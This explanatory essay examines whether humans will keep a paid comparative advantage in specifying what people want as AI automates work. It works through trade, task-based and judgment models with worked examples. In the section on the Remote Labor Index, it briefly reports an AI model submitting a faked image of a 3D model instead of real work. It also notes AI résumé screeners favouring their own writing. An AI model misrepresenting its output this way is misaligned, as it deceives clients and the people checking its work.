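# Whether humans will keep a comparative advantage in knowing human values

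## The claim that humans will always know best what humans want

If AI systems come to do most of the work that people are now paid for, people may still have one thing to contribute, which is saying what the work is for. Some economists and AI researchers therefore forecast that the most durable human job will be telling AI systems what people want and checking whether the systems have delivered it. In May 2026, the economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that people will never lose their comparative advantage at "knowing what we want". A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less of other goods to make one unit than a rival would, and it can have this advantage even if it is worse at making the good. Smith (2024) had already applied the concept to human jobs in general in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.

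Smith calls it alignment, meaning keeping an AI system's goals the same as people's goals. His model is Bill Lumbergh, the plodding boss in the film *Office Space*, who pesters his engineers for pointless paperwork but in doing so keeps them working, however inefficiently, for the company's goals. Smith expects the change to begin with verification, which is checking whether finished work is what the people it serves wanted. AI has made reports, code and slides easy to produce, so people who can tell whether they are useful are scarce, and he thinks the pay of those who check should rise relative to that of those who produce. He argues that as AI gets better at the objective side of quality, checkers will spend less of their effort on finding errors and more on judging whether the work serves its purpose.

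Smith limits the claim to what people want, as distinct from what makes them happy. People spend heavily on houses far from city centers that leave them less happy, and he does not suggest that they are good at foreseeing this. He also grants that an AI could conceivably know people much better than they know themselves. He thinks current systems are very far from that, and that even such an AI would probably not end the human job, because it would probably have goals of its own. This is a large concession, because the "always" in his thesis then depends on whether people can trust the AI and no longer on what they know.

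Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, who teach marketing at King's College London, made an earlier version of the claim in June 2023, in Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*. They argued that AI will eventually replace every job, and that the last to go will be "human feedback provider", a person who helps AI understand precisely what people want and when. Their example is a system that works out how much salt to put in each morsel of a meal for one eater's health and happiness. To do this, the system would have to run experiments on people, possibly in simulated realities. They say the job will end when a computer understands people completely, because such a computer could do anything a human can.

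Tuncdogan and Acar therefore see the work as temporary, and the person who does it as closer to a research subject than to a boss. Their argument that this work will outlast other jobs also has a gap, because it assumes that someone will keep paying for feedback until the computer's understanding is complete. If a rough understanding were good enough for most purposes, feedback providers could lose their jobs before plumbers do.

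### Well-defined tasks and the other kind

Both versions start from a contrast between well-defined tasks, which AI can master, and whatever is left over. A task is well-defined if people can fix a standard of success in advance and then check whether it has been met. Writing a proof in a computer-checked language such as Lean is a clear example. A mathematician states a theorem and writes out the steps, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules. The result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Somebody still has to choose a theorem worth proving and make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians had in mind, but those are separate tasks.

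It is hard to define a good wedding speech. A speech can meet every requirement one writes down (under six minutes, the names right, nothing about former partners) and still be bad. Smith suggests that a piece of writing is good if it fits its creator's purpose and the reader feels they got something valuable from it. For a wedding speech, these two tests can conflict, since the best man may want laughs from his friends while the couple's parents want something else. The couple may also not know what they hoped for until they hear it.

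Benchmark designers have also found it hard to write down what makes ordinary paid work acceptable. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents the original briefs for 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including product designs, architectural drawings, animations and data analyses. They first tried to grade the results with a detailed checklist for each project, but in work that is hard to specify, such as design, an AI's product could satisfy the checklist and still fall below professional standards. They therefore had people compare each product with the freelancer's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. These judges agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, which suggests that a standard can be fairly stable even if nobody has managed to write it down.

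### How far AI has come on each

AI has become much better at proving mathematical theorems. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, each released an AI-written, machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The statement concerns the permanent of an n × n table of numbers, which is computed by picking one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying them, and adding up the products over all the ways of picking. The determinant, familiar from algebra courses, is the same sum with minus signs on half the terms, and a computer can find it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. By contrast, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof shows any scheme of additions and multiplications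 for the permanent must have a size of at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c. For large n this exceeds every fixed power n^k, because n^k is only 2^(k log n).

*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, found the company's proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) points out that the Lean versions certify both companies' proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

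AI does not yet solve every problem that has a clear standard. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, but its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received (Fortnow, *Open No More*, Computational Complexity, 2026). P versus NP, roughly the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, is still open. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) advised readers not to expect an AI solution soon, while Aaronson declined to guess whether one would take a week or a year. Open problems like this refute the literal claim that AI can do every well-defined task. But they barely weaken the argument about human work, which requires only that AI do such tasks at least as well as people do, and no person has settled P versus NP either.

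Paid work is a harder test of this weaker claim. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, which the company announced on 9 November 2026, against 21.3% for its Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Despite this steep rise, human professionals still did better on more than half of the projects. Some of the failures are not matters of taste. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index's July update, describes a 3D modeling job in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of its 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the file and inspecting the geometry.

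Tests on one organization's own work point the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried leading models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of the six models tested, including Claude Fable 5.2, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The claim that AI can do all well-defined tasks, even in the weaker sense, is therefore still a supposition, though a less far-fetched one than it was a year ago.

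The index probably also overstates how well AI knows what humans want. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require interaction with other people, and made sure that each brief contained enough information to finish the job. A person had therefore already done the value specification, which is the work of stating, in words, examples or verdicts, what an AI system should aim for. The score measures how well AI carries out a wish that a client has written down, and is very little evidence of how well AI would have discovered that wish by itself.

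### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI can do every well-defined task.
2. Someone must say what people want done.
3. Humans do this better than AI, or at a lower opportunity cost (they give up less by spending their time on it).
4. This will stay true as AI improves.
5. So humans keep a role, and it is a paid one.

The first premise assumes the worst case for human workers. If it is false, people also have other work to do, and the conclusion may hold for less interesting reasons.

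People already do what Premise 2 describes. They label the data from which AI systems learn, score the systems' answers, and decide what a model should achieve and which safeguards it should have, as Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) describes. But the premise would be true however much instruction is needed, whether everybody spends the working day instructing machines or a few people do so for an hour a year.

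Premise 3 uses "or" to join two separate claims. Doing something better is an absolute advantage, while doing it at a lower opportunity cost is a comparative advantage, which is possible even for someone who does it worse. Smith's wording commits him only to the comparative claim, although several of his examples are about AI getting things wrong. He cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which language models that screened job applications preferred résumés they had written themselves, even when the content was equally good. He argues that humans had to decide they did not want this bias. He doubts that a second AI could do the checking for them, since it may have slightly different aims of its own.

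In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that if AI becomes far more intelligent than people across the board, people will find it difficult to instruct it sensibly. He sets aside whether it would want to obey. A person may know what she wants for dinner but have no useful view on the choices such a system would give her. Smith partly concedes this when he says that wishing for the right thing can be hard work, but he takes the difficulty as a reason to expect skilled jobs. Conitzer's argument gives some reason to doubt that people could do those jobs well, and the doubt grows as AI becomes more capable, which is a problem for premise 4. Tuncdogan and Acar reject premise 4 outright.

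The premises do not sufficiently support the conclusion's claim about pay. Employers pay people for knowing what others want, not for saying what they themselves want. Lumbergh, for example, is not paid for knowing his own desires, and he checks the engineers' work against what the company wants. One reader objected beneath the Noahpinion essay that software firms gave up this style of management partly because bosses turned out to be poor judges of what users needed. The objection shows that the argument's "we" shifts from each person individually to humans in general. Each of us may well have special access to our own wants, but that is no evidence that a human manager will understand a stranger's wants better than a machine does.

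### Three meanings of "knowing what we want"

The phrase covers at least three things, which the wedding speech can illustrate. Suppose the best man shows a draft to a friend of the bride, who says the bride will hate the joke about the boat. The friend is predicting a verdict. We can measure how often she is right, and an AI could compete with her on equal terms. When the bride hears the joke and hates it, she is forming the verdict, which nobody else can do for her. And if she asks the best man to leave the joke out, her request settles the matter because it is her wedding. She would have the right to give the verdict even if her friend were the better judge of what she will enjoy.

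If premise 3 is about prediction, it is an empirical claim that may hold for some people and questions but not others, and premise 4 is a bet against further progress in AI. Tuncdogan and Acar expect the job they describe to end because it exists only as long as AI predicts people imperfectly. This reading is also in tension with premise 1. If scoring predictions of people's verdicts is enough to make prediction a well-defined task, premise 1 already assigns that task to AI.

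If knowing means forming the verdict, premises 3 and 4 are nearly beyond dispute, since a machine's verdict on the joke would not be the bride's. Smith relies on this reading when he writes that in a sense "we are our utility functions", meaning that people are made up of their wants. But this reading implies very little about work, because an AI that can predict the bride's verdict may not need to wait for it, let alone pay her for it.

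If the claim is about rights, comparative skill doesn't matter. People could keep the final say over an AI that knows their wants better than they do, much as a patient may refuse a treatment that her doctor correctly expects her to be glad of. They could also lose the final say while still knowing best. Fortune (2016), in an article about which human job will be the last, describes an Isaac Asimov story in which machines elect the president after one citizen, the "voter of the year", gives them the last input they need, his opinion on the price of eggs. Even if the machines predicted the country's choice perfectly, the other citizens would still have lost their vote.

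## What comparative advantage implies when AI is better at everything

Smith's claim that people will never lose their comparative advantage at knowing what they want relies on a theorem about trade that the English economist David Ricardo published in 1817. In Ricardo's example, England needs the labor of 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal is better at making both, but it still gains by making wine and buying its cloth from England, because it gives up nine-eighths of a unit of wine to make a unit of cloth, while England gives up only five-sixths. Whenever two producers differ in these opportunity costs, they can together make more of both goods if each shifts toward the good for which it gives up less.

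Comparative advantage doesn't depend on a producer's overall skill. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, imagines two growers, Betty, who can produce 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam, who can produce 8 carrots or 2 bananas. A new technology then makes Adam ten times as productive at both. He can now grow far more of either crop than Betty can, but he still gives up four carrots for each banana, while she gives up only two, so she should keep growing bananas.

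The theorem applies when each producer has a fixed stock of labor and neither can add to its own by taking what the other needs to live. A unit of a good must also be equally useful whoever made it, and trading must cost little. These conditions hold well enough for cloth and wine, but each becomes doubtful when one of the producers is an AI.

### A trade between a person and an AI

Suppose one AI and one person can each write specifications of what people want and carry them out, and the AI is better at both.

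| | Execution per hour | Specifications per hour | Cost of one specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 units | 4 | 250 units of execution |
| Person | 1 unit | 2 | half a unit of execution |

Suppose the AI and the person need two specifications. If the AI writes them, this takes half an hour, which leaves it time for 500 units of execution, and the person can add one more unit in her hour. If the person writes them instead, the AI can execute for the whole hour and produce 1,000 units. That gives them the same two specifications and 499 more units of execution, so the person should write the specifications even though the AI is twice as fast at it.

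Any price between half a unit and 250 units of execution per specification leaves both sides better off. At the bottom of this range the person earns one unit for an hour's work, which is what she could make alone, and at the top she earns 500. Ricardo's theorem does not determine where between these two amounts her pay will fall.

### The ceiling on the wage

Suppose that the AI rents for p dollars an hour. It can write two specifications in half an hour, so nobody who can rent it will pay a person more than p/2 for two specifications, which is her whole output for an hour. There is also a floor, because she can always use the hour to make one unit of execution, which sells for p/1,000. Her hourly wage w therefore satisfies

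p/1,000 ≤ w ≤ p/2.

The wage depends on how many people there are. If buyers want more specifications than people can write, the AI has to write the rest, so a specification sells for a quarter of an AI-hour and people earn the full p/2. If people can write more than buyers want, they undercut one another and the wage falls toward the floor.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this to the price of a new car dropping from $50,000 to $296 in two years. The estimate comes from benchmarks of well-defined tasks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and the price of a good specification may be falling more slowly. But if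 the price of the whole AI-hour in the example starts at $100 and follows this trend, the ceiling on the person's wage falls from $50 an hour to $3.85 after one year and 30 cents after two.

Even after this fall, an hour at the ceiling wage still pays for half an AI-hour, which still yields 500 units of execution. If people bought only AI execution, someone earning the ceiling wage would be no poorer in the third year than in the first. She loses only on things whose prices do not fall along with AI's. Suppose a room stays at $30 a night because land is scarce. An eight-hour day at the ceiling wage pays for 13 nights in the first year, one night in the second, and about a thirteenth of a night in the third.

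Most people's spending lies between these extremes. If a worker spends a constant share s of her income on goods that stay scarce, and the rest on goods that get cheaper as fast as AI does, the purchasing power of the ceiling wage shrinks by a factor of 13^s a year. With s at 20%, it falls by about 40% a year. The real loss would probably be greater, because people can't cut back on food and shelter as they grow poorer, and the owners of AI might bid for the same land and energy. How well people live on such a wage therefore depends mostly on how scarce these goods remain, and very little on how good people are at specifying.

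### If AI gets better at specification

So far the AI has kept the same skills and only become cheaper. Suppose instead that developers improve its specification from 4 an hour to 2,000 and leave its execution unchanged. The AI now gives up half a unit of execution for each specification, as the person does, so neither has a comparative advantage. At 4,000 specifications an hour, the advantage reverses. The AI is then 2,000 times as good as the person at specifying what people want but only 1,000 times as good at execution, so the AI should do the specification and the person should do the execution.

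Her wage falls long before her comparative advantage reverses. If the AI can write 40 specifications an hour, it gives up 25 units of execution for each one. That is fifty times what she gives up, so her comparative advantage is still large. But two specifications are now worth at most a twentieth of an AI-hour, so her wage buys at most 50 units of execution, down from 500. If the AI can write 2,000 an hour, her wage buys at most one unit. Unlike a general fall in the price of AI, this kind of progress reduces how much she can buy even of the things AI produces.

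With many kinds of work, people's comparative advantage is greatest wherever AI's lead over them is smallest. Smith's "never" is therefore a forecast that AI will always have a smaller lead in knowing what people want than in nearly all other work, including nursing and bricklaying. The forecast may be right, because AI has improved fastest where a program can check the answer, and as long as that continues, the gap between its lead in execution and its lead in specification should widen. But Ricardo's theorem doesn't support the forecast. It guarantees people a comparative advantage in something, unless AI's lead is exactly the same in every task, but that could as easily be massage as knowing human values, and the work may not pay enough to live on.

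### Many tasks and a movable cut-off

Economists usually study automation with task-based models, which extend the two-good example to a whole economy. These models rank all tasks by how large a lead machines have over people, then find the cut-off between the tasks firms give to people and those they give to machines. In early versions, the cut-off was fixed by what machines could technically do, but in later ones it moves with prices, so a firm may leave a task to people even though a machine would do it better.

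Hendrickson states the rule in one line. Let w be the hourly wage and c the price of a unit of compute, meaning computing power, and let L(j) and A(j) be what an hour of labor and a unit of compute produce in task j. People should do the task whenever

w/L(j) < c/A(j),

that is, whenever a unit of output costs less if people make it. Rearranged, people should do the tasks in which AI's lead, A(j)/L(j), is smaller than the price ratio c/w. In the worked example, with an AI-hour as the unit of compute, the lead is 2 in specification and 1,000 in execution. People specify and AI executes as long as an AI-hour costs between 2 and 1,000 times as much as a person's hour, which are the same bounds on the wage as before.

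Suppose AI then becomes ten times better at everything, so that its leads grow to 20 and 10,000. If an AI-hour still cost ten times as much as a human hour, firms would now use AI for both tasks. Hendrickson argues that this could not last, because firms would want more compute and fewer workers, and wages would fall relative to the price of compute until people were again the cheaper choice for something. Running more AI agents would not prevent this, since each new agent needs compute and bids up its price. He also expects the number of tasks to grow, because people in a richer economy divide work more finely and invent new goods, and because cheap labor gives firms a reason to look for new uses for it.

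This is a good answer to the fear that people will have nothing to do. It is less reassuring about pay, because people stay employed only if their wages fall relative to the price of compute. That fall may make them poorer, or it may only mean that an hour of better AI has become more valuable. Hendrickson grants that comparative advantage is little comfort "if everyone is living at subsistence", and says the outcome depends on whether firms find it more profitable to invest in automation or in new work for people.

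### Does limited computing power protect jobs?

Smith made the optimistic case in 2024 using a standard economics textbook example. A venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but employs him anyway, because typing would take the investor's time away from deals. The secretary has a job because the investor can't copy himself. An AI company can run as many copies of its AI as its chips allow, so Smith's argument relies instead on limited compute, which AI uses and human brains do not.

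He gives an example in which a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour's medical appointment or $2,000 doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Using the gigaflop for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the patient should see the human doctor, even though the AI is five times as good at medicine.

The example works only while the $2,000 engineering job remains undone. Once AI is doing all the engineering worth more than $1,000, the next gigaflop goes to medicine, and the human doctor can then charge at most a fifth of what a gigaflop costs. Some critics expected compute to become very cheap. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the opportunity cost of using it for minor jobs keeps rising "without limit". Testing whether demand keeps pace with supply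 in this way requires a model of the whole economy, and two such models, discussed below, only partly support him.

Smith called this outcome possible, and perhaps likely, but not guaranteed. The main risk he named is that people and AI both need energy, and the owners of AI could bid the price of energy so high that others couldn't afford food. Horses lost out in a similar way, because although they had a comparative advantage in pulling things when motor vehicles arrived, they also took up urban land and people's time, which owners found better uses for. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Europe's horse population has fallen by 90% since 1890. Smith thinks governments would step in if AI's owners did bid up energy prices this way. He also thinks it may not come to that, because chip factories are so expensive that energy is far from the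 only limit on compute. When he republished the essay two years later, he added that readers could take it as a case for laws to stop data centers from using too much land and energy.

Newman (2024), in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, replied that at this point the argument is no longer about economics. If people keep their living standards because governments ration land and energy, they owe this to politics. This seems right, and Smith later came close to conceding it.

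Newman also objected that human work may be worse as well as slower. Nobody would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and it makes little sense to give valuable materials to the less careful worker. A reader of the post replied that AI would be too expensive for such jobs, because its owners could earn more by using it for fusion research or curing diseases. That may be true of work where mistakes do little damage, but a mistake in specifying what people want can often waste all the work that follows. In the worked example, a person who writes a specification saves the AI a quarter of an hour, or 250 units of execution. Suppose that the specification directs 25 hours of AI work, or 25,000 units, all wasted if it is wrong. If the person is even one percentage point more likely than the AI to get it wrong, the expected loss is 250 units, which cancels the whole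 saving. The same arithmetic favors people just as strongly if they are more accurate than the AI. For large projects, the choice therefore depends on who is better at specification, which is a question of absolute advantage.

Newman also objects that dealing with people takes time. An AI may finish a job in less time than it would take to explain it to a person, let alone find that person and agree on a price. If the AI can produce 4 specifications an hour, asking a person is worthwhile only if it takes less than 15 minutes of the AI's time. At 400 an hour, the limit is nine seconds. At that rate the AI gives up 2.5 units of execution for each specification, five times what the person gives up, so the person still has a comparative advantage in specification but may never get any work.

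Finally, Newman doubts that people could retrain fast enough as their comparative advantage moves from one job to another. Smith shares this worry. In his example, AI takes over medicine for ten years and medical schools decline. Compute then becomes too valuable in other uses to keep using it for medicine, and patients need human doctors again.

### Wages after full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines get closer to doing everything people can. It divides work into many small tasks, ranked by complexity. People can do all of them, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

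As long as many tasks lie above the threshold, labor is scarce and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital, which here means the machines. As the threshold rises, people crowd into the tasks that remain. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and K/L the amount of capital per unit of labor. Labor stops being scarce when

Φ ≥ (K/L) / (1 + K/L).

With ten units of capital per unit of labor, this happens when machines can do 10/11, or about 91%, of all tasks. Korinek and Suh work through this case for tasks that are strong complements. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall about 85% from their peak. At that point machines still can't do about 9% of tasks, but so many people compete for them that labor earns no more than capital does. So even if only people could do specification, it would not keep wages high unless there were enough of that work for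 the number of people seeking it.

More capital can make labor scarce again. If machines cannot do 5% of tasks, people's wage rises above the return on capital once there are more than 19 units of capital per unit of labor. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes the tasks moderate complements, Korinek and Suh's formula allows the wage to approach 400 times what people would earn if machines could do everything. Once machines can do every task, the wage immediately falls to the return on capital, however much people have saved. In the model, people also earned this much before any automation, so they are not destitute, but they lose everything they have gained since. The large gains come from tasks that AI cannot do at all. Smith claims only that people have a comparative advantage in knowing what we want, which earns the far lower wage if AI can also do the task. He acknowledged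 in a later note to his essay that the model implies a large fall in wages, though not to zero.

Korinek and Suh also find that scarce resources such as minerals can hold back growth and cause wages to collapse, while automating research can raise all incomes, including wages. If a society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, labor can stay scarce even when machines could do everything. People would then earn wages because society restricts who may do the work, rather than because they do it better.

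In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens in the long run if AI can do all work and the supply of compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed as the economy grows. His examples of bottlenecks include energy production, science and decision making, while hospitality, the arts and the work of judges may be supplementary. He proves that AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it, and that some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

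Restrepo explains why this doesn't contradict Ricardo. Suppose AI did all the execution and people did all the specification. Execution would grow with the number of chips, while specification would stay fixed because the number of people is fixed. If growth requires more of both, at some point it becomes worthwhile to use AI for specification as well. Ricardo's two-country example implies only that at least one country specializes. A large enough country makes both goods, and its costs set the price at which the small country sells. If specification counts as decision making, AI would end up doing most of it, even though people had a comparative advantage in it and did nothing else.

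Restrepo's formula for pay generalizes the ceiling in the worked example. People who work alongside AI earn the value of the compute it would take to replicate their work, and people in work left entirely to humans earn less, since otherwise firms would automate it. In his basic model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a positive constant. This supports Smith's view that AI's time never becomes free, but not his expectation that its opportunity cost rises without limit. If AI also does research, technology keeps improving, and Restrepo's equations imply that wages rise, but more slowly than output. In both cases, labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10^54, which would make all human brains together a negligible part of the total.

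Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages would be no lower than before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so competitive firms must pay them at least that much in total. But this holds only if labor and compute are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs farmland, its members have to outbid the owners of AI for it. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because wages and land rents combined would still rise. However, the entire gain could go to landlords rather than their tenants.

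### Work that comes in sequences

All these models let firms assign each task separately, but much work consists of steps that depend on one another. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that a firm may do best to give AI one of these steps even when people have the advantage at it. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps in a row, she needs to check only the report. If she does one of them herself, somebody has to check what AI produced both before and after that step.

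An example with invented numbers shows how this can outweigh an advantage. Suppose the data scientist takes 10 minutes to build the analysis by hand and 8 minutes to check AI's output. AI gets the analysis right 70% of the time, and she orders a new attempt whenever a check fails. If the analysis is the only task, she spends an average of 8/0.7, or about 11.4, minutes on checking when she uses AI, so she should do it herself. But suppose AI also fetches the data and drafts the report, and never fails at either. If she does the analysis by hand, she now spends 26 minutes in total, with 10 on the analysis and 8 each on checking the data and the report. If she leaves all three steps to AI, she needs only one check per attempt, so she still spends about 11.4 minutes on average.

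Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on which work tasks people already use AI for. They found that the steps AI does cluster together far more often than they would by chance. This could mean that neighboring steps resemble each other, so they also compared similar steps in different workflows, and found that AI was more likely to do a given step where it also did the steps next to it. Occupation databases don't record the order of tasks, so for part of the analysis they had a language model supply it. They found similar results for business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

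The data scientist in the example still defines the business question. But an analysis also involves many smaller decisions about what people want, such as whether a refunded purchase counts as a sale, or which customers the company can risk disappointing. Because these decisions come up in the middle of the chain, the firm could save money by not asking her, even if she would make each one better than AI does and at a lower opportunity cost.

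## Human judgment in economic models and in the labour market

Some economists use "judgment" to mean working out how good each possible outcome would be. An analyst exercises it when deciding whether a refunded purchase counts as a sale. In the trade models, judgment is one more task that takes up somebody's time. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) examine what judgment adds to a decision and how its contribution changes once AI has made forecasts easy to obtain.

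In their model, a decision-maker chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world θ. Her payoff u(x, θ) depends on both. Textbook decision theory assumes that she knows u and is uncertain only about θ, so after seeing a signal s she picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

max over x of E[u(x, θ) | s].

A prediction is a signal of this kind. She learns from it which states are more likely, but nothing about u. Agrawal and colleagues drop the assumption that she already knows u. She has to think about what an action would be worth to her in each state, which takes time and effort. They call this thinking judgment.

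They give the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, the choice would be easy. If it has only a probability, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief, which it can't work out from any estimate of the probability of fraud.

An AI system can make such choices by itself only if it has been given the payoffs or has learned them. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by scoring its actions with a rule called a reward function. In *Rise of AI will raise importance of good human judgment*, a 2017 Irish Times article, the same three economists call the job of setting these rewards "reward function engineering". Sometimes a person can set the rewards in advance, and the machine then acts alone. When there are too many situations to list, the person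 waits for the prediction and then decides what each outcome is worth. The article expected demand for human judgment to grow, but only the second arrangement gives the person regular work, since a machine can reuse a finished reward function in many decisions. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the effect on jobs ambiguous for a similar reason. Automating prediction can lead to automating the whole decision, or it can help a person decide better.

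### What a forecast does to the value of judgment

Suppose a couple must choose between a hall and a garden for their wedding party. The day is equally likely to be hot or windy. The hall is worth 2 to them in any weather. They haven't thought about how much they would like the garden in heat or in wind, and in each case it is equally likely to be worth 5 or −3 to them. Their expected result depends on whether they have a perfect forecast and whether they think through how much they would like the garden in each kind of weather.

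| | Without judgment | With judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Without a forecast | 2 | 2.75 |
| With a forecast | 2 | 3.5 |

With neither, the garden is worth 1 on average, so they take the hall, which is worth 2. A forecast alone doesn't help, because the garden is still worth 1 on average in either heat or wind. If they think about both kinds of weather but have no forecast, they choose the garden only if they would like it in both, which has a one in four chance. (If they would like it in only one, it is again worth 1 on average.) The average value is then ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 2 = 2.75. With a forecast as well, they need to like the garden only in the weather they will get, so the average value rises to ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 3.5.

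Judgment therefore adds 0.75 without a forecast and 1.5 with one. The economic case for optimism about human judgment is that better forecasts make it worth more, even though the couple are no better at judging.

Forecasts also reduce how much people need to think. In the model, thinking delays the payoff. If each day of thought has a probability λ of settling the question, and the payoff is multiplied by δ for each day's wait, the expected payoff is multiplied by λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ). The couple should think only if this factor is above 0.8 when they have no forecast, but 0.57 is enough when they have one, because they don't spend time on weather that won't happen. Forecasts can thus lead people to think about choices they would otherwise have left to a default.

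The effect reverses for people who already judge very quickly. Once the factor is above about 0.86, a little more speed is worth less to the couple with a forecast than without one, because the forecast leaves them only one kind of weather to think about. Agrawal and colleagues call prediction and judgment substitutes in this range, although judgment as a whole is still worth more with a forecast.

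### Judgment that loses value

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that AI can make some kinds of judgment worth less. Suppose the couple know that the garden is worth 5 on a dry day and −3 in the rain, and that rain and dry weather are equally likely. The garden is worth 1 on average and the hall is worth 2, so they book the hall. An aunt then remembers that the bride's grandmother planted the garden's roses, which adds 4 to a dry day there. The garden is now worth 3 on average, so the couple switch and gain 1. If she had instead remembered that the groom's father has hay fever, which takes 4 off a dry day there, the couple would have kept the hall and gained nothing.

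Now suppose a perfect forecast predicts a dry day. The couple will choose the garden whether or not anyone mentions the roses, so knowing about the roses is no longer useful. But it is now useful to know about the hay fever, which reduces the garden's value to 1 and means they should go back to the hall.

Judgment is valuable only when it changes a choice. People without good predictions choose the safe action, so they benefit from someone who notices hidden opportunities. Good predictions lead them to take more risks, and they then benefit from someone who notices hidden costs. If a person is equally good at noticing both, better prediction raises the value of her judgment only if S − r > 2(R − S), where S is the safe payoff and R and r are the good and bad payoffs of the risky action. In the garden example the left side is 5 and the right side is 6, so the condition fails. A perfect forecast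 halves the value of her judgment there, whereas it doubled it in the earlier example. The couple now have a fair idea of what each outcome is worth and need someone only to spot exceptions.

The 2018 paper also explains why people may leave decisions to a machine even where their own input would help. A person who watches too many decisions becomes worse at judging each of them. Suppose a manager is responsible for 100 decisions, each with a hidden cost that a machine would miss. She saves $20,000 each time she notices the hidden cost in 10 of the decisions, and $1,000 each time in the other 90. If she watches only the 10 large ones, she notices 90% of the hidden costs and saves $180,000. If she watches all 100, she notices half and saves $145,000. She should therefore leave the 90 smaller decisions to the machine, even though she could improve any one of them.

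Agrawal and colleagues say that when a manager leaves a decision to a machine, the manager keeps formal authority but the machine has the real authority. They find that if decisions with large hidden costs or opportunities become more common, people should concentrate on a narrower range of decisions and leave more kinds to machines. People could therefore be better judges than AI in every case and still make only a small share of the decisions.

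### When a machine guesses the verdict

These models assume that people have a comparative advantage in judgment, so they can't show that it exists. In a footnote to their 2019 paper, Agrawal and colleagues write, "we assume that only humans can do judgment". They thought this reasonable because, apart from simple experiments in closed environments, AI then had no way to work out a person's payoffs.

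Suppose instead that an AI tries to guess what the couple would decide if they thought it over. They are choosing between the hall and the garden as in the first example, and they have a forecast of heat or wind. The AI guesses correctly with probability q, whichever way they would decide, and books the garden when it expects them to like it. The expected result is

½ × [5q − 3(1 − q)] + ½ × 2 = 4q − 0.5.

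If the AI is right 90% of the time, this comes to 3.1. The couple would get 3.5 by thinking for themselves, so their own judgment adds 0.4. If the AI is right 98% of the time, their judgment adds 0.08. In general it adds 4(1 − q), as long as the AI's accuracy, q, is above 62.5%. Below that, the couple would do better to ignore the AI's guesses and book the hall. Human judgment therefore becomes more valuable as AI gets better at predicting the weather, but less valuable as AI gets better at predicting what people will say.

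More decisions could make up for this. According to the 2017 article, cheaper prediction leads people to make more decisions, which gives them more occasions for judgment. When the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, the value of asking a person falls by four fifths, so the number of decisions would have to grow fivefold to keep the total value the same. Even then, people would get work only if asking them cost less than 0.08 each time.

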